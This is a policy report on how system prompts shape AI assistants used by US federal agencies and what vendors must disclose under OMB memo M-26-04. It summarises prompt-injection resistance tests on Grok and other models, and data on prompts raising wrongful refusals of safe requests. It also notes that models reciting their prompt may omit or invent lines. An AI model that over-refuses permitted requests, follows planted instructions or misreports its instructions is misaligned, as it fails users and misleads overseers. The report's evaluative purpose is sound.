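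Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, got a more encouraging result over shorter conversations. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at up to 12 turns. The average share of answers that both did the task and followed the rule fell only from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, averaging 62.4% and falling 10 points. A newer or larger model is therefore not always safer.

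In 88.6% of the failures that Zhu and Yuan examined, the model could still restate the rule it had just broken. So if an official asks an assistant "What are your instructions on appeals?", even a perfect answer is very weak evidence that the assistant will follow them.

Reminding a model of its instructions seems to help it follow them. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from their instructions levelled off, and that reminding the model of its goal reduced them. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to between 90% and 100%. An agency's software could repeat the most important rules with each question, though this would use more tokens.

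### Effects on refusals and bias

Agencies may want to use a system prompt to make an assistant more careful. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) examines what such prompts change. A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at telling them from safe ones, or it may just be refusing more requests of all kinds.

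To separate the two, they borrowed a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Higher is better.
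- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures its reluctance to refuse. Lower means that it refuses more readily.

One study tested 13 models under eight families of prompt. The average c, the threshold for refusing, was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The average d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer, changed much less. It ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 in the reported comparisons and depended mostly on the model. More explicit instructions also made models refuse more readily, without reliably improving their ability to tell the requests apart.

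For example, if a model has a d′ of 2.4, a stricter prompt that moves c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the share of unsafe requests it refuses from 74% to about 82%, but also raises the share of safe requests it refuses from 4.0% to 6.7%. If a public-facing assistant gets 100 unsafe and 10,000 safe requests a day, the stricter prompt stops seven or eight more unsafe requests each day and blocks about 270 more safe ones. That may be a good trade for some services but a very bad one for a benefits helpline. An agency that wants fewer errors of both kinds should probably look for a different model before it rewrites the prompt.

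The evidence is thinner for the most advanced models. Gupta and Tanwisuth sent 850 requests to each of ten open-weight models, but only 28 to 30 each to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used a small language model to label the responses, and in a check on these three models, its final labels matched a human's 69% of the time.

A system prompt can also introduce bias that its writer didn't intend. *Position is Power* (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic information about an audience, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The models' descriptions of demographic groups were generally more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap tended to be greater in larger models. An agency might write "You are assisting elderly veterans" into its prompt to set the right tone, but could get more negative answers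 than if the veteran had mentioned his age himself.

Deliberate slant is easier to produce. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked small models to summarise transcripts and scored the summaries' political neutrality from 1 to 5. One biased prompt lowered the average from 4.24 to 2.14, even though the models had the transcript. That prompt seems to have come from the user's side of the conversation, so the result shows how easily prompts can sway such models but doesn't isolate the effect of a system prompt.

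### Grok 4 under three prompts

In July 2025 SplxAI, which sells security testing and protection for AI systems, ran its attack tests on Grok 4. The model passed fewer than 1% of the security tests with no system prompt, about 90% with a basic prompt, and a few points more with a prompt that SplxAI had hardened against attack. SplxAI had a commercial reason to show that hardening works, but by its own figures the basic prompt accounted for nearly all of the gain.

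A change from under 1% to about 90% is a very large effect, but roughly one attack in ten still got through, which is consistent with the unreliability described above. The condition without a prompt is relevant to agencies that build on an API and write their own instructions, and GSA has planned a similar comparison.

McCauley and colleagues' later results show that such an effect depends heavily on the model and cannot be judged by reading the system prompt alone. The researchers planted instructions in material that models retrieved with their tools, and varied the warning in the system prompt. Grok 4.20 resisted the planted instructions 31.0% of the time with no warning, 63.7% with a brief one and 88.9% with a detailed one. The detailed warning barely changed Qwen 3 235B's rate, which went from 5.4% to 5.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 100% of the time with or without it.

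### Prompts combined with training and filters

A vendor could fairly object that nobody relies on a prompt alone, because training and filters back it up. On this view, a rule that a model follows 95% of the time is good enough if another layer catches most of the violations.

Decent evidence supports both parts of this reply. OpenAI trains its models to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by developer, user and tool instructions. It reports that training them on conflicts between these instructions makes them more responsive to safety rules in system prompts. OpenAI is describing its own product, but GPT 5.4's score in the HiddenLayer study fits this claim well.

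Kariyappa and Suh had models review their own drafts against the higher-priority instructions and rewrite any draft that broke one. This cut failures to follow rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and increased the median response time by 48%. Checking the incoming request in parallel added only 17% but couldn't catch mistakes that first appeared in the answer.

The gains were smaller against attackers who could adjust each attempt after seeing the last response. Against them, the better of the two checks cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%. Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules persisted under both checks.

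The reply also depends on the second layer checking for the right thing. The Azure filter on some USAi models, for example, would pass a polite but wrong answer about an appeal deadline. Kariyappa and Suh's method worked because the checker was given the actual instructions.

To show how reliably a system prompt controls a particular assistant, an agency or vendor would need to test the complete product against the agency's own rules, varying the wording of questions, using conversations as long as real ones, and counting wrongful refusals as well as violations. Repeating the tests with the prompt or the filter removed would show what each contributes. If an assistant breaks a rule in none of 300 independent trials, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% for requests of that kind. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Far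 fewer trials could be reasonable for an assistant that drafts newsletters, but probably not for one that tells people when they can appeal.

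## What vendors must disclose to agencies

To compare an assistant with and without its system prompt, an agency needs either the prompt or a vendor willing to switch it off. Since December 2025, federal agencies have had a standard list of things to ask vendors for, but the system prompt is in the optional part.

### The executive order's offer to vendors

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

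President Trump's order told OMB to let vendors meet the transparency condition for neutrality through "disclosure of the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". A vendor can therefore keep its system prompt private and hand over test results instead. The order has no equivalent provision for truth-seeking, which is sensible because an instruction to be truthful is poor evidence that a model's answers are true.

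The principle concerns what the end user can see, but under OMB's guidance vendors give the documents to the agency. A claims examiner could use an assistant every day without seeing the prompt that her contracting office has on file, so disclosure to the agency does not seem to make a judgment in that prompt "readily accessible" to her.

### The terms of M-26-04

OMB issued the guidance on December 11, 2025. It covers every language model an agency procures, regardless of how the agency plans to use or modify it. Agencies must also ask about models inside other software they buy. The guidance exempts national security systems, models under a free open-source license, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administrative work.

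The main dates are:

- From December 11, 2025, every new solicitation or order for a language model must include contract terms on the Unbiased AI Principles.
- By March 11, 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give their own users a way to report answers that violate the principles.
- Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend.
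- On December 11, 2027, the memo expires unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The current discounts on ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise run for at least a year past the expiry date. Existing contract terms would presumably still bind the vendor, and the executive order has no end date. But an agency that wrote a new contract in 2028 would have no OMB list to work from.

### What agencies must request and what they may request

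Vought sets a minimum list of disclosures that agencies must request in every solicitation, and an enhanced list for agencies that decide they need more. The table sorts both lists by subject.

| Subject | Minimum list | Enhanced list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of use | Acceptable use policy | Controls that the agency can set, such as custom instructions |
| The model | Model, system and/or data cards | System-level prompts, steps to improve factual accuracy, filtered topics, red-teaming, foreign training, changes made to satisfy foreign rules |
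| Test results | Whatever scores the cards include | Bias tests and their methods, benchmark scores |
| Help for users | Tutorials, developer guides or similar | Tools for comparing models, features that cite sources |
| Complaints | A channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles | Nothing further |
| Additions by a vendor that didn't develop the model | Nothing | System prompts, filters, fine-tuning and other controls |

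A model card is a developer's summary of how it trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. Neumann and colleagues point out that cards usually leave out the system prompt. An agency that collects everything on the minimum list will therefore probably still not have the prompt.

System prompts come up in three places on the enhanced list:

- Under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", an agency may ask for the system-level prompts that guide the model's answers, particularly where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation.
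- Under "Enterprise-Level Controls", it may ask about tools that let it add instructions to the developer's prompt. The reply would tell the agency what it can write itself and nothing about the text already there.
- Under "Third Party Modifications", it may ask a vendor that didn't develop the model which prompts it has added.

An agency can therefore follow the memo without requesting a system prompt. It must obtain "sufficient information" to judge whether the model complies, but an official could decide that a card and some benchmark scores are sufficient. Vought notes, however, that agencies may want additional documentation for public-facing assistants.

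Vought's advice against demanding "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights" would be a weak reason for a vendor to withhold its system prompt. The president's order lists the prompt as something to disclose in the same sentence that lists weights as something to protect.

### What makes a disclosure enforceable

Vought tells agencies to state which of these requirements are "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". Roughly, a requirement is material if the government's decision to award the contract or pay the bill depends on it. (A material change, which may oblige a vendor to notify the agency, is a separate idea.)

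The label helps an agency terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order also requires contracts to make the vendor pay for removing the product if it doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the memo bans no particular model and only makes agencies demand information. But the firm warns vendors that failing a material requirement could lead to termination, exclusion from federal contracting or liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment.

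A vendor's disclosure obligations depend on what the agency asked for. If the contract doesn't mention the system prompt, the vendor can keep it secret without breaching the contract.

### How three departments applied the memo

The Energy Department issued its version on May 8, 2026, about two months after the March deadline. Its acquisition letter gives contracting officers a ready-made clause. Contractors must always supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the system's capabilities and limits, a data card and user guidance. They must provide information about their system prompts only "at the Government's request".

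Even then, the contractor must provide only "information sufficient to describe" the prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A one-page summary could arguably meet that requirement, so a contracting officer who wants the actual text of the prompts, with dates, should request it explicitly.

The clause is stricter than OMB's memo in some ways. Contractors must test for bias, recheck their compliance every year, and pass the clause on to every subcontractor. If they don't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment.

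But the letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying, whereas Vought's memo covers any model an agency procures. The letter also excludes, for now, the contracts under which companies and universities run Energy's national laboratories. The clause therefore probably doesn't cover a pilot of Grok as a general chatbot at one of those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, which was under way in early 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026).

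The Interior Department acted before the deadline. In January, McInerny and Brandon (2026) signed a memo, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that told contracting officers to require enough information to judge compliance and referred them to Vought's appendix. The memo did not add its own request for prompts.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote five AI clauses, which its officials signed in April 2026 and posted in May. According to HUD's summary, the transparency clause covers a contractor's use of AI, the model's characteristics, its training data sources and its features for explaining answers. A separate list, HUD's *AI Technical Requirements*, is much more detailed. Vendors must identify every outside model they rely on, with its version, and log "administrative model changes". Neither the summary nor the list mentions system prompts, so a vendor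 could give HUD a full inventory of its models without disclosing the instructions they run under.

### When the reseller doesn't have the prompt

An agency that buys Claude or Gemini through a reseller has a contract with a company that may never have seen the developer's prompt. Vought's memo does not oblige the developer to cooperate. He writes that the information available will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the distributor, and he asks agencies to take that into account.

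Contractors made the same point when GSA asked for comments on its draft AI clause in the summer of 2026. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators have neither the technical access nor the bargaining power to make developers disclose information. GSA had proposed that its clause override the contractor's commercial agreements, but the Coalition said this would make contractors liable for missing information without helping them get it. Jenner & Block added that some developers have no contract with the government and may not even know they are supplying it.

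The Coalition asked for a safe harbour, a rule that a contractor isn't liable for a developer's refusal. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA made some of the changes industry groups had requested before the clause's start date of October 19.

The contractors are largely right about the facts, but a complete safe harbour would leave nobody answerable for the missing layer and give developers even less reason to share it. An agency could instead require the reseller to disclose everything it added and state in writing what it couldn't get. The agency could then ask the developer directly, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the developer refuses, the agency at least knows it has read only part of the prompt stack and can test more heavily or buy something else.

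Crowell & Moring advises vendors to review their agreements with resellers and integrators for this problem. The best time is before signing, when a reseller still has leverage.

### When someone edits the prompt after disclosure

A disclosed prompt may be out of date within a day. Vought says in a footnote that agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds "new AI enhancements, features, or components", but a one-line edit to a prompt arguably isn't any of these.

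Neumann and colleagues criticise the memo for treating prompts as static, with no record of revisions or of how the layers fit together. They find a similar gap in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. The EU code does go further for the most advanced models, where the developer's specification is supposed to include the system prompt and the model's evaluators should receive it.

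The Department of Energy's yearly recheck is far too infrequent to catch this kind of edit. The update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was live for 16 hours. Someone could add the same lines the day after one annual check and delete them the day before the next, and both disclosures would be accurate.

As a better safeguard, McInerny and Brandon suggest that Interior require vendors to meet performance standards before they deploy a new version and to roll back any version that fails. This would help with prompts only if the contract counts an edited prompt as a new version. At a minimum, an agency should ask for every version of the prompt, with the date and time it went live, so that after an incident it can work out which instructions were active.

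### Checking that the disclosed prompt is the one in use

Even an up-to-date disclosure is only the vendor's statement. xAI blamed Grok's July 2025 posts on a line that was missing from its published prompts, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the omission was careless or deliberate.

Asking the assistant to recite its prompt is not a reliable way to learn what the prompt says. Many models have instructions to refuse, according to Neumann and colleagues, and a model that does answer may omit some lines or make up others.

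A digital fingerprint would work better. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma produces a different string. The check would go like this:

1. The vendor discloses the prompt, and the agency computes its hash.
2. For each request, the vendor's server computes the hash of the prompt it sends to the model and records it in a log.
3. The agency compares the strings. If they differ, the prompt has changed.

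If software fills in a prompt template for each user, the vendor would have to record the template's hash separately from the data the software inserts. HUD already asks vendors how they make model versions tamper-evident, and it could ask the same about prompts.

Checking the log would catch forgotten edits and careless copying, but not a vendor that set out to deceive the agency, because the vendor's own software writes the log. To guard against deception, the agency would need an inspector with access to the live system, or it could run the application itself and write its own prompt. Even then, it might not see text that the model's developer adds.

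An agency can also do a rough check of the disclosure without the vendor's help. It could give the disclosed prompt to the same model through USAi's API, then ask both this copy and the vendor's product the same few hundred questions. If the product refuses 60 questions out of 300 and the copy refuses 15, something undisclosed is probably affecting the product, though it might be a filter rather than another prompt. Matching results would be weaker evidence that the disclosure is complete, because a hidden instruction about one company or topic would show up only if a tester happened to ask about it.

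The threat of legal penalties partly fills the gap. If accurate disclosure is a material requirement of the contract, a vendor that knowingly supplies a false prompt and then bills the agency runs a serious risk of being penalized.

### The nutrition website that sent people to Grok

In February 2026, the administration's website for its new dietary guidelines, realfood.gov, invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". The link led to grok.com, xAI's public chatbot. After Nextgov/FCW asked the administration about it, the site's wording changed from "Grok" to "AI", but the link still went to Grok.

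Kyle Diamantas, who heads the Food and Drug Administration's food programme, promoted the feature as "AI integration", according to STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*. A visitor could reasonably have taken the chatbot for part of a government service. Mullin (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* that some of the chatbot's answers contradicted the guidelines the site was meant to promote.

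A White House official told Nextgov/FCW that this was the publicly available version of Grok, "which is also an approved government tool." The White House and the health and agriculture departments didn't answer questions about whether the link was part of a government contract, why they had chosen Grok or what safeguards it had.

Vought's memo applies to models that an agency procures. If no agency bought this service, it didn't require xAI to give the government a model card, a prompt or even an address for complaints. The official's remark doesn't help much, because GSA's deal covers an edition for federal agencies, and documents about that edition wouldn't necessarily describe the instructions behind grok.com.

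So members of the public may have had less protection than federal employees who use Grok at work. xAI could also train its models on their conversations unless they created an account and changed the settings. OMB could close this gap by applying the minimum list to any chatbot that an agency's website presents as a source of answers, whether or not the agency paid for it. The list wouldn't need to cover ordinary links to outside websites, though some cases would be hard to classify.

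### Objections to the memo

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects to OMB letting vendors evaluate themselves. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has long lobbied OMB for independent evaluations. She argues that a card's usefulness depends on its details, which Vought doesn't specify. xAI released Grok 4 without a card. In the one it published later, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave few substantive details about how it was reducing it. The card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias".

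Hickok also says that OMB's earlier purchasing memo, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation and that M-26-04 doesn't mention it. This part of her objection is weaker, since Vought presents the new memo as a complement to the old one, and agencies still have to follow both. Interior tells its evaluation teams to test products themselves as far as feasible. But most of the evidence an agency gets on political bias will probably come from the vendor. Under Energy's clause, for example, the contractor runs the bias tests and the department gets summary results if it asks.

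Her second objection is that the words "to the extent practicable" create a "massive loophole" for existing contracts. When she wrote in March 2026, the government already had deals with most of the large developers. But the loophole is smaller than she suggests, because the memo also covers every new order. An agency that ordered Grok in January 2026 needed the new terms even though GSA had signed its deal with xAI in September 2025. An agreement that incorporates GSA's AI terms has since replaced OpenAI's $1 deal. The loophole now covers only orders from before December 11, 2025 that no agency has needed to extend.

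Neumann and colleagues also object that the memo doesn't say how to test a prompt's effects, which is harder to answer. Vought mentions system prompts under every heading of the enhanced list except "Model Evaluations", so a vendor could satisfy an agency with a prompt that reads well but the model often doesn't follow. OMB could fix much of this by asking for test results with any prompt, although it's unclear whether anyone can measure neutrality well enough.

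### The vendors' replies

According to Neumann and colleagues, vendors keep prompts private to protect proprietary information, defend against prompt injection and extraction, and preserve safety rules.

The trade-secret argument has some force for integrators, whose prompts may be a large part of what they sell. GSA's June draft classified system prompts created for the government as government-owned data. The Coalition objected that such terms could cover prompt libraries and methods that a contractor uses for many customers. But that objection concerns who may own or reuse a prompt, not whether an agency may read one in confidence, as agencies do with other commercial secrets.

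Security is a much stronger reason to withhold a prompt from the public than from a few officials. Attackers often extract prompts anyway, so a vendor shouldn't rely on secrecy to keep its product safe. Anthropic and xAI already publish prompts for their consumer products.

The practical objections are the best of the three. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, pointed out that a company building on someone else's open-weight model can't audit how the developer trained it. GSA's draft also let the government keep its test methods secret until it moved to terminate a contract, and set no minimum time for fixing a violation. The association accepted that publishing exact tests would encourage companies to build models that pass them and do little else. It asked for a general description of the benchmarks and a set period for fixing violations.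 Those requests seem fair, especially since the president's order calls for a "reasonable period to cure".

The Coalition argued that neutrality depends substantially on the base model's training and weights, "not the integrator's system prompts". That may be true of an integrator that adds a few lines about tone, but it isn't true in general, since xAI traced Grok's worst posts to three instructions. The Coalition's proposed remedy is still reasonable. Before making a contractor pay, the government would have to show a link between the violation and something the contractor itself did. An agency could look for that link by running the same model with and without the contractor's prompt, but only if it had asked for the prompt.

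## Truthfulness and neutrality as standards for testing

Running a model with and without a contractor's prompt helps only if the agency can score the answers. The Unbiased AI Principles are the nearest thing federal buyers have to a standard, but President Trump's order includes no test for them. People also use the word "bias" for several different faults, and a test that catches one can miss the others.

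### The two principles

Truth-seeking applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The Federal Register text sets two requirements for ideological neutrality. Models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user prompted the judgment or it is "readily accessible" to the user. Vought repeats both requirements in his memo but leaves out "such as DEI". He also notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

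The exception clearly covers a speechwriter who asks for the best case against a tariff and gets a one-sided answer. It may also cover a published prompt. If a vendor tells its assistant to "prefer free-market solutions" and links to the full prompt from the chat window, any user can see the judgment, so the vendor has a decent argument that it has kept to the second part of the principle. The first part has no such exception, and an agency could still object that the tool isn't neutral. The order doesn't define "readily accessible", so it is less clear whether the phrase covers a prompt on GitHub, where xAI publishes Grok's, if the employee using the assistant has never heard of the site.

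The word "intentionally" may limit the principle further. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. Across ten models and 37 languages, perplexity was higher for texts by far-right and nationalist parties than for texts by social-democratic ones. The pattern was much the same before and after the models were trained to follow instructions, which suggests that most of it comes from the original training text. Perplexity is only indirect evidence of how a model will answer a question. But if a slant does arise this way, it could exist without any developer intending it, and reading a prompt would not reveal it.

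### Four meanings of "bias"

- Factual error is a false answer, here one that suits a political side. The order's example is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. A tester can look for such errors by comparing answers with a reliable source.
- Uneven treatment of mirrored questions means that the model helps one side more than the other with the same task. Testing for this requires pairs of requests.
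- Volunteered opinion is a judgment that nobody asked for. If a user asks how a bill would work and the model adds that Congress ought to pass it, that is volunteered opinion. A tester can ask neutral questions and count the unrequested judgments.
- Unequal treatment of groups means that the model treats people differently by race, sex, religion or a similar trait. The order describes a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but complied for other races. To find this, a tester changes only the group named in the request.

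Some cases fit more than one meaning. The refusal to celebrate white people's achievements is also an uneven response to requests that differ only in the race named. In the order's third example, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That is an opinion, but whether the model volunteered it depends on what the user had asked.

A model can also score well on neutrality by being less truthful. If it said with equal confidence that vaccines cause autism and that they don't, it would treat both claims evenly, but half of its answers would be false.

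This makes a single "bias score" hard to use. In September 2025, GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said that USAi shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores, and that the testing draws on NIST controls and commercial tools (FedScoop, *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, 2025). Before choosing a model by this score, an agency should ask GSA which of the four faults it measures.

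### How a paired-prompt test works

Vought's memo gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a vendor's bias evaluation. Anthropic published a method of this kind in November 2025, and *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of whether neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, adopted its scoring rules. An agency could run the test like this:

1. Write two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as "Write a paragraph arguing that states should require photo ID to vote" and "Write a paragraph arguing that states should not require photo ID to vote".
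2. Send each request in a new conversation, under the system prompt that employees will actually use.
3. Show both answers to a judge, usually another language model, which picks one of three verdicts on whether they are even-handed.
4. Have the judge rate each answer separately for compliance, on a five-level scale, and for hedging, which includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats.
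5. Subtract the "pro" answer's ratings from the "con" answer's.
6. Repeat with several hundred pairs.

Suppose a model is asked to argue for photo ID laws and gives three brisk arguments. Asked to argue against them, it gives two arguments and then a long passage on why many people support the laws. The judge decides that the pair favours the pro side. On a scale from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (refusal), the pro answer might get 1 and the con answer 2, a gap of +1. If the hedging scores are 1 and 4, the hedging gap is +3. So the model did the task both times but undercut only the case against ID laws. If the judge finds 164 of 200 pairs even-handed, the model scores 82% for even-handedness.

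The average gap can be misleading because "pro" and "con" refer to a proposal, and conservatives support some proposals and oppose others. A model that always hedged more for conservatives could therefore have an average gap near zero. The agency has to record which party usually takes which side before it averages the gaps.

The judge might also overlook tone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores sentiment and helpfulness separately, using pairs such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model that wrote equally thorough profiles of both presidents, one warm and the other grudging, should score well on helpfulness and badly on sentiment.

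### What the public tests found

The most widely reported comparison is Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It covered six models and used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. The even-handedness scores were:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
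| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic wrote the test, made two of the six models tested and used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. Neither Claude model came first, which is mildly reassuring. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts (*Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*). The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, so its score is probably the least certain.

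eWeek called the top scores "basically a statistical tie". If all 1,350 pairs were independent, the three points between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be too many to put down to chance. But the test has nine pairs per topic on average, and a model that slips on one question about guns will probably slip on others. With 150 independent results, a three-point gap could easily be chance. The gap between Llama 4 and the rest is far too large for that.

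The scores alone don't show which system prompt, if any, each model ran under, so an agency should ask for the test configuration along with the score.

A month earlier, OpenAI tested its own models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes the test, which measured five kinds of bias, including personal opinions, lopsided coverage and language that inflames the user. Each topic had five questions ranging from liberal to conservative, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, which reported a 30% reduction in bias with GPT-5. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The Decoder reported that strongly liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the difference seemed smaller in GPT-5. OpenAI's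 test can detect opinions a model volunteers, which a test built on requests for one-sided essays would mostly miss. Agencies now buy later models from both companies, so neither set of scores describes the current products.

Two studies give reason to distrust any single score for political slant. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a standard political questionnaire in 300 configurations and 14 languages. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected a model's position. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested eight models in twenty multi-turn role-play scenarios. At the peak stages, the models strongly expressed about 0.75 more political values, out of ten, than when asked directly. An agency that tests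 only single questions could miss a slant that appears later in a conversation. It would do better to vary the wording and report the range of scores.

### An instruction to avoid controversial subjects

GSA's chat tool on USAi has instructions to redirect requests on polarising topics quickly. This could produce an excellent neutrality score even if the user learns nothing. For example, the assistant's answers would match perfectly if it responded to both photo ID requests with "That's a debated issue, and I can help you with something else."

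Whether the score goes up depends on the judge. In Anthropic's check, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Suppose the model that scored 82% gave real answers to both sides in 190 of its 200 pairs. With the instruction added, it deflects both sides in 180 pairs, and a lenient judge rates 192 of the 200 as even-handed. The score rises to 96%, while the number of pairs with two real answers falls from 190 to at most 20.

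A refusal can itself be biased, so a score that leaves refusals out can hide bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, against at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding refusals and rejected premises made both Qwen models look much less biased. An agency should therefore report the even-handedness score alongside how often the assistant answered both sides, only one side, or neither.

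Avoiding polarising subjects may be right for some tools. A benefits helpline, for example, doesn't need to debate immigration. But it will get questions such as "Which non-citizens qualify for food assistance?", which touch on a polarising subject and have a legal answer. Redirecting that question would poorly serve the truth-seeking principle, and the person asking might miss a benefit. The instruction would work better if it told the assistant to decline requests for its opinion and answer questions about the rules. The agency could then test the two kinds of question separately.

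### From "unbiased AI principles" to "reasonable efforts"

GSA tried twice to write the principles into its contract clause before it settled on something narrower.

| Version | What the contractor must do | Ideological content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Bans intentional partisan judgments and names DEI |
| June 2026 draft | "Ensure" that the model follows them | Keeps the ban, drops DEI and lists ways to introduce a slant, including system prompts |
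| Autumn 2026 clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity | Drops the ban |

The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned partisan judgments even when the user asked for them or could readily see them. A vendor could therefore have followed the president's order and still broken the contract. The June draft was stricter in another way. Jenner & Block noted that a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by citing a model provider's commercial practices.

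GSA's autumn version keeps the March wording that lets the government run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and other factors it chooses, Will reported. Contractors must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, although GSA removed the list of those principles. It is unclear whether GSA's softer wording satisfies the executive order and OMB's memo, which still bind agencies.

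### The dispute over ideological content

The administration argues that Americans will increasingly learn and get information through AI, so a slant built into a model can distort what they are told. It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private products, but says that as a buyer the government has an obligation not to procure models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

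The argument about procurement is strong, because an agency answers for what its assistant tells the public and needn't pay for one that lectures people. Chatterjee's results, and Lerner and Yvon's, also give some support to the claim that models lean left. They are much weaker evidence that developers deliberately built in that lean, which is what the order prohibits.

The order's account of dogma also causes a problem because it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. If a personnel officer asks what research has found about unconscious bias, a truthful model should describe the findings and the disputes about them. The exception for judgments the user asked for should protect that answer, but "unsolicited ideological content" has no settled meaning, and a hostile official could interpret it to cover the answer.

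Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this worry with Will. She favours testing models for bias but said ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". She fears that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with companies whose models produce it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks even the accuracy wording leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor. He still considers the final clause better balanced than the drafts, with less opportunity for political abuse.

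The government's power to suspend a model makes the worry more serious. The June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time". A vendor that depends on federal sales might change its prompt after one phone call from an official, without anyone running a test.

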